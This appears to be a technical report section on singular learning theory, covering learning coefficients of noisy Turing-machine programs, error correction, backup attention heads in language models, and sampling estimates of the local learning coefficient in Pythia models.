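The coin flip halves every program's learning coefficient, so it does not change which of two programs has the smaller one. However, Murfet and Troiani suggest that $\mu$ could be too small to notice in an experiment. If $\mu$ is one in a million, the divergence behaves like $e^2$ only when $e$ is well below one in a million. A learner would need far more than a million examples to detect differences that small, and with fewer examples it would behave much as if there were no coin flip.

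Murfet and Troiani associate a program with the whole loss function in a small neighbourhood of its code. We can describe this function by its derivatives of every order (slopes, curvatures and so on). The learning coefficient, a single number calculated from this function, indicates how large the program is. The function contains much more information than this number, so it may also indicate which program it is.

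### Error syndromes and influence functions

An error syndrome, a term from the theory of error-correcting codes, is a record of which reads of the code went wrong during a run, and how. In two steps of detectA, the next-state entry of a rule has eight possible uses. If the rule applies in the first step, the universal machine compares the resulting state with each of the six rules in the second step, which accounts for six uses. If no rule matches, the machine keeps that state, which is the seventh use. The eighth is when the rule applies in the second step and its entry directly determines the final state. The symbol and the move have six possible uses each. This makes 20 uses per rule and 120 in total. For each of the 120, the error syndrome records whether the read was correct or which wrong value it returned.

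Let $w_i$ be the probability of one particular misreading, such as "reject" instead of "accept" in a certain rule. At the program itself, all these probabilities are zero. The influence function of this misreading is the rate at which it causes mistakes:

$$g_i(x) = \left.\frac{\partial e(x,w)}{\partial w_i}\right|_{w=0}.$$

Murfet and Troiani show that $g_i(x)$ is the number of uses at which this misreading makes the final state wrong on input $x$ when every other read is correct. If there are two such uses and $w_i = 0.001$, the chance of a wrong final state is about 0.002.

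### Curvature as overlap between errors

If all the $w_i$ are small, hardly any run contains more than one misreading. The chance of a mistake is then approximately the sum of the separate contributions, $e(x,w) \approx \sum_i g_i(x)w_i$. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

$$H(w) \approx \sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}[g_i(x)g_j(x)]\,w_iw_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}\bigg|_{w=0} = \mathbb{E}[g_i(x)g_j(x)].$$

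Each entry of the Hessian is therefore twice the average product of two influence functions. It is large if the two misreadings tend to cause mistakes on the same inputs. Murfet and Troiani prove similar formulas, involving syndromes with several misreadings, for all higher derivatives.

Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, and the influence functions of two misreadings are $g_1 = (1,2)$ and $g_2 = (2,4)$. The average of $g_1^2$ is $(1+4)/2 = 2.5$, the average of $g_1g_2$ is $(2+8)/2 = 5$, and the average of $g_2^2$ is $(4+16)/2 = 10$. If instead $g_2 = (2,1)$, the last two averages are 2 and 2.5. The two matrices are

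$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 5\\ 5 & 10\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 2\\ 2 & 2.5\end{pmatrix},$$

with determinants 0 and 2.25.

In the singular case, the second misreading raises the chance of a mistake twice as much as the first on every input, so raising $w_2$ by 0.001 and lowering $w_1$ by 0.002 leaves that chance unchanged to first order. On these inputs, the two parts of the code appear to have the same role, with one more sensitive than the other. In the invertible case, the first part matters more for the second input, and the second part matters more for the first. A change in one part cannot offset a change in the other on both inputs, so the two parts have distinct effects.

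A singular matrix does not always mean a smaller learning coefficient here, because probabilities cannot be negative. At the program, $w_1$ is zero, so we cannot lower it to compensate for an increase in $w_2$. In the singular example, $H$ is approximately $2.5(w_1+2w_2)^2$. The allowed points with $H \le \varepsilon$ form a triangle whose area is proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$, the same as in the invertible case. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ could also be negative, the near-optimal region would be a long strip and $\lambda$ would be $1/2$. A misreading that never causes mistakes by itself does lower the coefficient, because its probability can rise from zero without increasing $H$ to second order.

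### Branches in a program

Murfet and Troiani use the formula to show how a branch in a program appears in the Hessian. Suppose a program determines which of two kinds of input it has, then runs a separate set of rules for each kind. A misreading in the rules for one kind causes no error on inputs of the other kind. For example, if there is one input of each kind, two misreadings in different branches might have $g_1 = (3,0)$ and $g_2 = (0,1)$. Their product is zero on both inputs, so the corresponding entry of the Hessian is zero.

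If we list the rules that classify the input first and the two branches after them, the Hessian has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} C & D_1 & D_2\\ D_1^\top & B_1 & 0\\ D_2^\top & 0 & B_2\end{pmatrix},$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the blocks for the two branches. The first row and column need not contain zeros, because a mistake in classification can affect both kinds of input.

Zeros between two groups of rules that each matter are good evidence of something like a branch. Influence functions are counts and are never negative, so an entry can be zero only if no input in the data is sensitive to both misreadings. An unused rule also produces zeros, but its whole row is zero. The evidence depends on the inputs, however, and a wider range might reveal an overlap.

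### The full calculation for detectA

Murfet and Troiani worked out the Hessian for a natural solution to detectA with the following rules.

| Rule for | Symbol to write | Next state | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| blank in reject | blank | reject | stay |
| blank in accept | blank | accept | stay |
| A in reject | A | accept | stay |
| A in accept | A | accept | stay |
| B in reject | B | reject | right |
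| B in accept | B | accept | stay |

The machine starts in the state reject on the first letter. It moves right past any Bs, and if it finds an A it switches to accept and stays there. In the experiment, the machine runs for two steps on the six strings with one or two letters, all equally likely.

Of the 30 possible misreadings, 24 never cause a mistake by themselves. For instance, it does not matter what the machine writes over a B, because it moves on at once. The table shows the influence functions of the other six.

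| Rule and misreading | A | B | AB | BA | AA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blank in reject: go to accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A in reject: go to reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A in accept: go to reject | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B in reject: go to accept | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B in reject: stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B in reject: move left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

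The 2 in the row for "stay" has two causes. On the string BA, the machine should move right and find the A. If it misreads the move while checking the rule for A in reject, it compares a B with an A, so no rule matches and the state remains reject. If it misreads the move while checking the rule for B in reject, both that rule and the rule for A match. The rule for B comes later in the list, so it overwrites "accept" with "reject" on the staging tape.

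The last two rows are multiples of the second row, and the first four rows are independent. The Hessian therefore has rank 4, so $H$ is curved in only four of the 30 directions. One of these directions corresponds to a single entry, the next state for A in accept. Misreading this entry makes the output wrong for three of the six strings, and none of the other five misreadings affects those three. Misreading it with probability $w$ adds about $w^2/2$ to the loss. A programmer would also expect this entry to be critical, since the machine uses it in the second step whenever the string starts with an A.

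The dependent rows give two more directions without curvature. Along one, the probability of misreading "right" as "stay" rises while the probability of misreading the rule for A in reject falls twice as fast. Murfet and Troiani note that these directions leave the space of noisy codes, but still regard them as a non-obvious relation between two parts of the program.

Half the rank gives a lower bound of 2 on the local learning coefficient. Because none of the six harmful probabilities can be negative, the true bound is 3. The other 24 misreadings can still cause mistakes in combination. If the machine writes a B over the A in the first step and then misreads the rule for B in accept, it can end in reject. Such combinations do not affect the Hessian, so we would need higher derivatives to find the exact value of $\lambda$.

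### Can a posterior tell two algorithms apart?

Two programs that both solve a task exactly have the same log loss on every dataset, so the data alone cannot distinguish them. Their neighbourhoods can still have different learning coefficients. If they do, the free energy formula implies that the posterior odds in favour of the neighbourhood with the smaller coefficient grow as a power of the number of examples $n$. With coefficients of 3 and 4 and 10,000 examples, the odds are roughly 10,000 to one, ignoring slower-growing terms.

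Murfet and Troiani call the resulting view "structural Bayesianism". On this view, Bayesian inference is often sensitive to the internal structure of the algorithms that calculate a model's probabilities, and can favor some structures over others. The posterior concentrates on programs that, in their words, "not only predict *well* but predict *properly*".

Waring gives a small example in which two solutions have different coefficients. The tape holds a counter, then a letter, then two As, and the head starts on the counter. If the counter is 0, the machine halts at once. If it is 2, the machine moves right along the string. After two steps, the square to the right of the head must contain an A. Setting the letter to A ensures this, and so does setting the counter to 2, because the machine then moves past the letter.

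Let $h$ be the probability that the counter is 2, and $k$ the probability that the letter is A. The chance of a mistake is

$$(1-h)(1-h^2)(1-k).$$

If the counter is 0 and the letter is A with probability 0.9, the machine makes a mistake 10% of the time. If the letter is B and the counter is 2 with probability 0.9, it makes a mistake only 1.9% of the time, because at least two draws must go wrong before the B reaches the target square. Squaring the chance of a mistake gives $\lambda = 1/2$ near the first solution and $\lambda = 1/4$ near the second. Waring's text gives $1/6$ for the second, but that would require another factor of $1-h$. With 10,000 examples, the difference in $\lambda$ favours the second solution by a factor of about ten.

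The evidence from detectA is weaker. Murfet and Troiani also consider a second machine for the same task, from *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, which erases each letter it reads and moves left once it has found an A. They compare the two machines on a single misreading, the next state for A in reject, and find the same influence function for both.

Counting the remaining errors in the same way shows that the machines do differ elsewhere. The second machine moves off the A onto a blank, so its second step relies on the rule for a blank in accept instead of the rule for A in accept. Misreading "right" as "stay" on the string BA causes two errors in the first machine but only one in the second, because the second has erased the B. These differences change the entries of the Hessian, but its rank is 4 for both machines. A difference in curvature alone changes the free energy only by a constant,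 so nothing in their Hessians implies that the posterior's preference between the two algorithms would grow with more data.

Murfet and Troiani also warn that the smaller terms of the free energy may be important in program synthesis. With few examples, a slightly wrong program with a small learning coefficient can have higher posterior probability than any correct one. Clift and colleagues call such programs "siren minima". They suggest that these may be one reason gradient descent so often gets stuck when used to find programs, though they did not test this.

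### How much depends on the set-up

The geometry depends on the universal machine, as in the earlier example of a machine that looks up part of a program's result in a table. It also depends on the order of the rules on the description tape, though nobody would say that reordering them produces a different algorithm. In detectA, misreading "right" as "stay" causes two errors on BA partly because the rule for B follows the rule for A. If the rule for B came first, the rule for A would overwrite the wrong result and only one error would remain. The rank of the Hessian would still be 4, which suggests that some features of the geometry are more robust than others.

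By a theorem, changing the universal machine changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. Murfet and Troiani know of no comparable theorem for geometry and are not sure what form one would take. Clift and colleagues see a practical use for the geometry's dependence on the machine. If the universal machine has a common subroutine built in, codes can call it in one step, which changes the learning coefficients. The designer of a programming language could therefore make some programs easier to learn.

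The method of drawing values is another choice. Murfet and Troiani derive theirs from linear logic, which keeps track of how many times a proof uses each assumption. They encode the universal machine as a proof and then follow each use of an entry through it. They accept that one could define the same model without logic by listing the uses. The machine can also be encoded in several ways, which may lead to different geometry. They claim to have found a mapping from programs to singularities that preserves structure, but they don't claim it is the only one. Unused parts of the code would also be degenerate in many other continuous versions of a Turing machine, but Murfet and Troiani expect that in most of these, small changes to the code would not correspond in any exact way to meaningful changes in the computation.

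The fixed running time is a more serious limitation. Even if two programs halt on every input, choosing a $t$ large enough for both may not be enough, because a misreading can send a program into an endless loop. The geometry may then keep changing as $t$ increases, even after the correct outputs have stopped changing. Waring allows a different time limit for each input but still requires one. Murfet and Troiani think it would help to show that programs that tend not to halt after a misreading have very little posterior probability, but they haven't proved this.

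Restricting the inputs to a finite set is a smaller limitation, because the head can reach at most $t$ squares on either side in $t$ steps, so only finitely many differences between inputs can matter. The choice of inputs still affects the result. Waring proves that for a finite set of tests, the learning coefficient depends only on which tests occur, not on how often. For example, omitting the string BA would make three of the six influence functions in the detectA table zero and reduce the rank from 4 to 3.

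Finally, some of the geometry might have no computational meaning. Murfet and Troiani express every derivative of $H$ in terms of misreadings, so formally all of the geometry has a meaning. They think this is probably too strong. For example, an average involving several simultaneous misreadings is a well-defined property of a program, but few programmers would call it part of the algorithm. Murfet and Troiani cannot settle the question without a definition of computational structure.

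### What is missing for neural networks

Some of this carries over directly to neural networks. If a network outputs a single number, the derivative of that output with respect to a weight plays the role of an influence function. Each entry of the Fisher information matrix from earlier in the report is then an average product of two such derivatives, which is the same form as the Hessian formula. Murfet and Troiani point out that a small change to one weight is also a small, local change to the algorithm. They therefore hypothesize that the geometry of a network's loss reflects its internal structure too.

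The connection may be closer for neural networks in one respect. Weights can usually go up or down, whereas the probabilities in a noisy code start at zero and can only rise. A dependence like the one between $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ therefore gives a network a direction in which its weights can move, which can lower the learning coefficient.

A neural network lacks a known code. We can interpret a misreading in detectA because we know the rules, the universal machine, and what each entry is for. A network's architecture takes the place of the universal machine, but no one has divided its weights into entries with known purposes. Without such a division, we can tell from a zero in the Fisher matrix that two weights affect different inputs, but not what either weight does.

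Murfet and Troiani derive the geometry from a known program, but someone studying a trained network would have to infer the program from the geometry. No theorem guarantees that this can be done. Quite different programs might have the same geometry, and reordering the rules shows that one algorithm can have several geometries.

Programs in this setting are also exact corners of the space, and they solve the task perfectly. Trained networks at best come near such points, so the theory would need a tolerance, as Furman's proposal does. The size of the calculation is another obstacle. Murfet and Troiani had to work through 30 parameters and two steps by hand to find the second derivatives for detectA. The Hessian of a network with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, and finding the interactions it misses requires higher-order derivatives.

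## Why a simpler program can be a longer one

Daniel Murfet's 2024 post *Simple versus Short* argues that the learning coefficient $\lambda$ does not measure program length, even though a program that leaves part of its code unused tends to have a small $\lambda$. A program that corrects its own errors needs extra instructions, which raise $\lambda$, but small changes to the rest of its code do less harm, which lowers $\lambda$. The net effect can be a lower $\lambda$.

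### How error correction lowers λ

Take a noisy code with $d$ entries, each with one possible wrong value, and let the universal machine draw afresh every time it reads an entry. Suppose that it makes $N$ reads in a run, and that the output is right on every input as long as at most $k$ reads go wrong. If every entry has an error probability of at most $r$, the chance of a wrong output is at most

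$$\binom{N}{k+1}\,r^{k+1}.$$

The loss $H$ is the average square of that chance, so it is at most a constant times $r^{2(k+1)}$. Every code with $r$ below a constant times $\varepsilon^{1/(2(k+1))}$ is therefore within a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. These codes fill a $d$-dimensional cube whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/(2(k+1))}$. The near-optimal region is at least as large as this cube, so

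$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(k+1)}.$$

With no error correction, $k=0$ and the bound is the regular value $d/2$. Murfet and Troiani derive the same bound from the fact that all derivatives of $H$ of order less than $2(k+1)$ vanish.

The original post considers one entry at a time, with no errors elsewhere, and gives a weaker bound of $1/(k+2)$. For $k=1$ that is $1/3$, whereas the argument above gives $1/4$. The post's own formulas support the stronger bound, because each coefficient of the loss is a sum of products of two derivatives of the error probability, and these derivatives are zero below order $k+1$.

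In Murfet and Troiani's setting, no program can correct every error. The machine's answer is its final state, and if it misreads that state in the last step, no later step can correct the error. The September 2026 version of their paper therefore applies the bound only to a chosen set of misreadings and fixes the probability of all others at zero. In detectA, 24 of the 30 possible misreadings never cause a mistake by themselves, so $k=1$ for these 24, and $\lambda$ is at most $24/4 = 6$ if no others can occur.

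This restricted bound does not cover the full space of noisy codes, but a similar argument does. Let the $d_p$ protected misreadings have probabilities up to $r^{1/(k+1)}$, and let the $d_u$ unprotected ones have probabilities up to $r$. A wrong output then requires either one unprotected error or $k+1$ protected ones, and both events have a probability of at most a constant times $r$. It follows that

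$$\lambda \le \frac{d_u}{2} + \frac{d_p}{2(k+1)}.$$

For detectA this gives $3 + 6 = 9$, so with the earlier lower bound of 3, $\lambda$ is between 3 and 9.

### Running the same code three times

Murfet and Troiani trace the idea of correcting errors by repetition to John von Neumann, who showed that a machine with unreliable parts can still compute reliably if it repeats each step and takes a majority vote.

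Suppose that a program has 100 entries, reads each one once, and fails if any read goes wrong. Its chance of failure, $p$, is approximately the sum of the 100 error probabilities. The loss is $p^2$, and $\lambda = 50$. Now let the machine run the same code three times, with new draws each time, and return the majority answer. It fails if at least two runs fail, which has probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

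If $p$ is 1%, the chance of failure falls to about 0.03%. The loss is now approximately $9p^4$, so $p$ can reach a multiple of $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ instead of $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ within a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. If the voting never fails, $\lambda$ falls from 50 to 25, which equals the bound for $d = 100$ and $k = 1$.

The voting program also needs code to restore the input, count the runs and compare the answers. Murfet and Troiani warn that simple voting may help only if this code is protected from errors. But each unprotected entry adds at most $1/2$ to $\lambda$, by the bound for the full space. With 20 control entries, $\lambda$ is at most 35. With 49, it is at most 49.5, so a program almost 50% longer than the original can still have the smaller learning coefficient. The voting program also takes about three times as long to run.

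This advantage appears only with a lot of data. Suppose that any error in the 20 control entries is fatal, the prior is uniform and the excess loss is exactly $H$. A Bayesian learner that compares the evidence for both programs then starts to prefer the voting program at roughly 400,000 examples. With fewer examples, it prefers the shorter program, even though that program has the larger $\lambda$.

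### Storing three copies of an entry

Redundancy can also raise $\lambda$. Suppose that a program stores one critical entry in three places, reads each copy once, and uses the majority value. Let the copies have error probabilities $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$. For small errors, the loss is

$$H \approx (w_1w_2 + w_1w_3 + w_2w_3)^2.$$

Each copy can have an error probability of about $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so the near-optimal volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ and $\lambda = 3/4$. One copy can have a much larger error probability if the other two are very accurate, but such codes do not change the exponent. A single entry has $\lambda = 1/2$, so the two extra copies make the program more complex by this measure, even though it fails less often.

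Adding more copies raises $\lambda$ further, towards 1. With five copies, the vote can correct two errors and $\lambda = 5/6$. Correcting $k$ errors by majority takes $2k+1$ copies, and each copy adds $1/(2(k+1))$ to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ always exceeds $1/2$. If the machine could recognise a corrupted copy, one good copy out of two would be enough. The loss would then be $w_1^2w_2^2$, which has the same $\lambda$ as a single entry and a multiplicity of 2.

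One voting scheme reruns the code, and the other stores copies of the entries. Rerunning the code reads the same entries more times, so each entry can be less reliable, and no entries are added except for the control code. Storing copies adds entries, and the code must specify each one. The example with three copies shows why it can be misleading to study one entry at a time. When the other two copies are fixed at their correct values, changing the third has no effect, so each copy seems to contribute nothing to the learning coefficient, although the three together add $3/4$.

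### What counts as redundancy in a neural network

These results do not carry over directly to neural networks, because a changed weight has the same wrong value every time the network uses it. If a network applies the same layers to the same input three times, it gets the same wrong answer each time, and a vote cannot correct it. The first scheme works for noisy codes only because the noise is drawn separately for each read.

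Storing copies works differently too. Suppose that a network averages three copies of a weight and computes

$$f(x) = \tfrac13(w_1+w_2+w_3)\,x.$$

The loss depends only on the sum of the three weights, and errors in weights, unlike error probabilities, can offset each other. The extra copies therefore leave $\lambda$ at $1/2$, the same as for one weight.

$\lambda$ falls only if the effect of small weight errors vanishes to first order, as in the earlier example $f(x) = w_1w_2^2x$ at $(1,0)$. Reducing the effect by a constant factor doesn't lower $\lambda$. For example, if another part of the network cancels 90% of the effect of changing a weight, this saves 3.3 bits at any tolerance, but $\lambda$ is still $1/2$.

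### Backup attention heads

Murfet wrote in the post that nobody knew whether neural network training favours run-time error correction, but suggested "backup heads" as a possible example. An attention head is one of several units in a transformer layer that move information between positions in the text. A backup head is one that compensates when researchers disable another head.

The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Three heads help the model complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the intact model favours the right name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up most of the loss. When the researchers removed the three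 heads and held backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell sharply, so the change in the backup heads' outputs repairs the answer.

Similar repair occurs in many other models. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it across several model families on ordinary text, but the repair was incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that it can also occur between whole attention layers, and called this surprising because nobody removes a layer in normal use, so the capacity to compensate "appears to be a waste of parameters".

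Murfet's argument may explain this apparent waste. A solution that tolerates damage has more neighbours that also fit the data, so it gets more posterior probability even if the damage never happens. But the argument applies to a Bayesian learner and does not show that gradient descent also favours such solutions.

Later evidence suggests that backup heads are less like the error correction in Murfet's argument than they first appeared. Removing a signal once cannot show whether a backup switches on after a failure or always varies its output with the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the signal's strength gradually instead of deleting it. In each of four language models that judged statements true or false, they altered one or two neurons that carried about half of the total effect on the answer. They then measured how later components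 responded, a total of 81 across the four models.

For 68 of the 81 components, the response changed reliably and roughly linearly with the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of these 68, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. A component that opposes a signal is already active in the intact model, and it opposes the signal less as the signal weakens. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test this way followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. Gong and colleagues instead describe the backup heads as dormant until the main heads fail.

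If the response is linear, it cancels a fixed fraction of any small disturbance. Like the 90% cancellation above, this shortens the description of the weights by a constant number of bits but does not change $\lambda$, unless the cancellation is exact. These experiments do not settle whether self-repair lowers $\lambda$, because they change a component's output, whereas $\lambda$ depends on changes to the weights. But they do mean that observing self-repair in a network is not enough to conclude that its learning coefficient is smaller.

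In the post, Murfet also speculates that a reinforcement learning system that gains control of its environment might use that control to correct its own mistakes, so a simpler policy would be enough. This might connect a preference for small $\lambda$ to the emergence of goal-directed behaviour. The post's argument is about errors in a program's code, but one commenter took it to mean that training selects programs that are robust to errors in their *inputs*. The commenter also suggested that large networks run many short programs on overlapping sets of neurons, and that these programs would have to keep correcting the interference between them. If so, the network would need error correction in normal use as well.

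### Short on which machine?

The post *Simple versus Short* warns against assuming any fundamental connection between the simplicity bias of Bayesian learning and "any simple notion of 'description length'". In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues proved that $\lambda\log n$ is the leading term of a code length. This result is compatible with the warning, since the post had also predicted that singular learning theory could supply a correct treatment of description length. When a commenter asked whether the 2025 paper had done so with Murfet's help, Murfet agreed.

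A program's length is measured on a universal machine that reads every bit without error, whereas the code length in the 2025 theorem is relative to one statistical model. For a neural network, that model is the architecture. For noisy codes, it is a universal machine and a rule for how reading errors occur.

In the voting example, the longer program has the smaller $\lambda$. If each entry has two possible values, the original program takes 100 bits to write down, and the voting program with 20 control entries takes 120. With a million examples, $\lambda\log_2 n$ is 997 bits for the original program and at most 698 for the voting program. The terms that this formula leaves out cancel most of the difference here, so the preference for voting doesn't appear until 400,000 examples. All solutions to a task give the same distribution, and the theorem uses the smallest $\lambda$ among them, so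 a longer program that corrects errors can shorten the code for that distribution.

Locating a 100-bit program takes 997 bits because the continuous prior gives zero probability to any error-free code, so most of the bits specify how close to zero each error probability is. If the prior instead gave some fixed probability to error-free codes, those bits would not be needed. With a uniform prior over those codes, the 100-bit program would be about a million times as probable as the 120-bit one, regardless of how much data there was. A Bayesian learner therefore prefers the 120-bit voting program only if it treats exact codes as points in a continuous space.

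## Measuring complexity and structure in trained networks

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a trained transformer, because no known method comes close to resolving the singularities of a function of millions of weights. Researchers instead estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) by moving the weights at random around their trained values and measuring how much the loss rises.

### The sampling estimator

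The standard estimator comes from Lau and colleagues. It uses random weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$, drawn from the density

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w^*\|^2\right).$$

The first term makes weights with a low loss more likely, and the second is a penalty that keeps the samples near $w^*$. The estimate is the mean rise in loss multiplied by $n\beta$:

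$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\Big).$$

This works because of the volume law. Write $t$ for $n\beta$, and suppose that the multiplicity is 1 and the penalty is negligible. The volume of weights with an excess loss close to $K$ is then proportional to $K^{\lambda-1}$, and the sampling density multiplies this volume by $e^{-tK}$. The excess loss of the samples therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/t$, and multiplying that mean by $t$ gives $\lambda$. For example, if $t = 10{,}000$ and the loss is $w^2$, the mean excess loss is 0.00005 and the estimate is $1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the mean excess loss is half as large and the estimate is $1/4$.

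Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. One estimate takes five stages.

1. Start at the trained weights $w^*$.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples.
3. Take a small step downhill and back towards $w^*$, and add random noise to every weight.
4. Repeat many times and record the loss at each step.
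5. Discard the early steps, average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$.

With step size $\eta$ and batch loss $L_m$, stage 3 is

$$\Delta w = -\frac{\eta}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big) + \text{noise of variance } \eta.$$

Each step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training. For a language model with 6.9 billion weights, each estimate took Urdshals and colleagues about 3.5 hours on one GPU.

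### What the settings do

The product $n\beta$ sets the tolerance. If $\lambda$ is 100, the samples have an average excess loss of 1 at $n\beta = 100$ and of 0.01 at $n\beta = 10{,}000$. The recommended value in Watanabe's theory is $\beta = 1/\log n$, which gives an $n\beta$ of about 72,000 for a million examples.

The penalty strength $\gamma$ determines how far the samples can move in flat directions. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give a formula for its effect when the loss is quadratic. If the curvatures are $\mu_i$, the estimate is

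$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i+\gamma}.$$

A direction adds nearly $1/2$ if its curvature is far above $\gamma/n\beta$ and almost nothing if it is far below. With $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, a direction of curvature 10 adds $1/4$ and one of curvature 0.1 adds only 0.005. If $\gamma$ is very large, the estimate therefore reflects little of the loss's shape. If $\gamma$ is too small, the samples may move to weights with a lower loss than $w^*$, which can make the estimate negative. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes repeated LLC estimates for one trained model with only the sampler's settings changed. The estimates had a log-linear relationship with $\gamma$, so two estimates are comparable only if they use the same settings.

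Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting for accuracy. If it is too small, the samples do not spread out fully and the estimate is too low, while too large a step size causes numerical errors that make the estimate too high or infinite. Too few steps also make the estimate too low, and a loss that is still rising at the end of the run is a sign of this.

The formula also assumes that $w^*$ is a minimum, which is often false in the middle of training. In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) calculates the estimate for a loss surface that is a tilted plane. If the slope is 1, $n\beta$ is 100 and $\gamma$ is 100, the estimate is $-100$, because the samples move to points with lower loss than $w^*$.

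Cai instead uses the variance of the loss, following an earlier proposal by Imai. A gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/t$ has variance $\lambda/t^2$, so multiplying the variance by $t^2$ also gives $\lambda$, without the loss at $w^*$. Random batches add noise to the variance, so Cai estimates this noise by measuring the loss several times at each sampled point, then subtracts it. In small digit-recognition networks, noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance at one point in training. The method does not remove the effect of a slope, however, and gives $+100$ on the tilted plane.

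### Checks against known values

Deep linear networks are the main test case, because mathematicians have found exact learning coefficients for them. Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and their estimates of the coefficients were close to the theoretical values. The estimates stayed accurate when the team used weights found by gradient descent instead of exact minima.

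The formula in this test gives the smallest LLC among all the optimal weights of a network, but the LLC at a randomly chosen optimum may be larger. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, solved this problem by constructing weights whose own LLC they could calculate. They tested the most degenerate optima in networks with up to about 100 million weights, and less degenerate ones in networks with up to about 10,000.

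Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. Each was accurate on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average was accurate. SGLD's estimates were also too low at the most degenerate optima, though accurate at the others. RMSProp-SGLD, which adapts the step size to each weight, was accurate over a wider range of settings, but its estimates were too high at the less degenerate optima. These biases matter when comparing solutions because a sampler's error can depend on the degeneracy it is supposed to measure. Still, RMSProp-SGLD usually ranked networks correctly. It also fails conspicuously when the step size is too large, whereas SGLD can return a plausible but wrong number.

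There is no proof that any of these samplers works here. The loss of a linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so for two or more layers its slope grows faster than the standard convergence proofs allow. Mathematicians have proved that the basic algorithm can diverge for losses of this kind. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that explaining why it succeeds near a minimum is an open theoretical problem.

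### What nobody can check in a large transformer

Researchers don't know the true $\lambda$ of any large transformer, so they can only check whether an estimate is stable and changes in plausible ways, and a stable estimate can still be wrong. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran these checks on single attention heads in a small language model, where RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent estimates over training but SGLD did not.

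Urdshals and colleagues urge caution about their estimates for Pythia, a family of open language models, for several reasons. The setting $\beta = 1/\log n$ did not give stable results, so they used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, but the estimates depend on $\beta$. They also call the estimates unrealistic, since they are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights.

The estimator's formula suggests that the estimate went wrong because the sampled networks behave very differently from the trained one. At $n\beta = 30$, an estimate of 150 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 5 nats above that of the trained weights, which is large given that guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. The estimate therefore gives little information about the weights that preserve the trained network's behaviour.

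In November 2026 Ji and colleagues reported this problem in Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights. Under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. A penalty strong enough to prevent this almost entirely determined the samples. They therefore defined a region where the predictions hardly change, requiring a KL divergence of at most 0.02 among other conditions, and studied one component of the network at a time within it.

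Within this region the loss was almost exactly quadratic, and terms above second order typically changed the estimate by well under 0.1%. But the curvatures ranged continuously from large to tiny, with no gap separating the directions that matter from the rest. Each tenfold increase in $n\beta/\gamma$ roughly quadrupled the estimate over much of the range. The estimate never levelled off, as an estimate of a true limiting exponent eventually would. We can therefore state a complexity for a network like this at a given scale, but these measurements do not give a single LLC. The result supports the earlier objection that trained networks have many small singular values but few that are exactly zero.

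### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues also tested their estimates against a more practical measure of complexity, which was how much they could compress a model before its loss rose by a fixed amount. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints (saved copies) from steps 2,000 to 90,000 of training. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared unstable.

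Their main test was quantisation. They placed evenly spaced levels across a range of values, moved weights outside the range to its ends, and rounded every weight to the nearest level. For each number of levels, they chose the range that kept the loss lowest. They found the smallest number of levels that raised the loss by no more than 0.5, roughly where the loss began to climb steeply. Models with a higher estimated LLC needed more levels. Straight lines fitted separately to each model had an $R^2$ of about 0.98 or higher.

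These fits leave out some checkpoints, so the high $R^2$ applies only to selected stretches of training. The plots show the omitted checkpoints as faint points, and the paper gives no rule for choosing them. For the models with 14 million and 70 million weights, the checkpoint at step 90,000 is missing altogether because the quantisation method failed on it.

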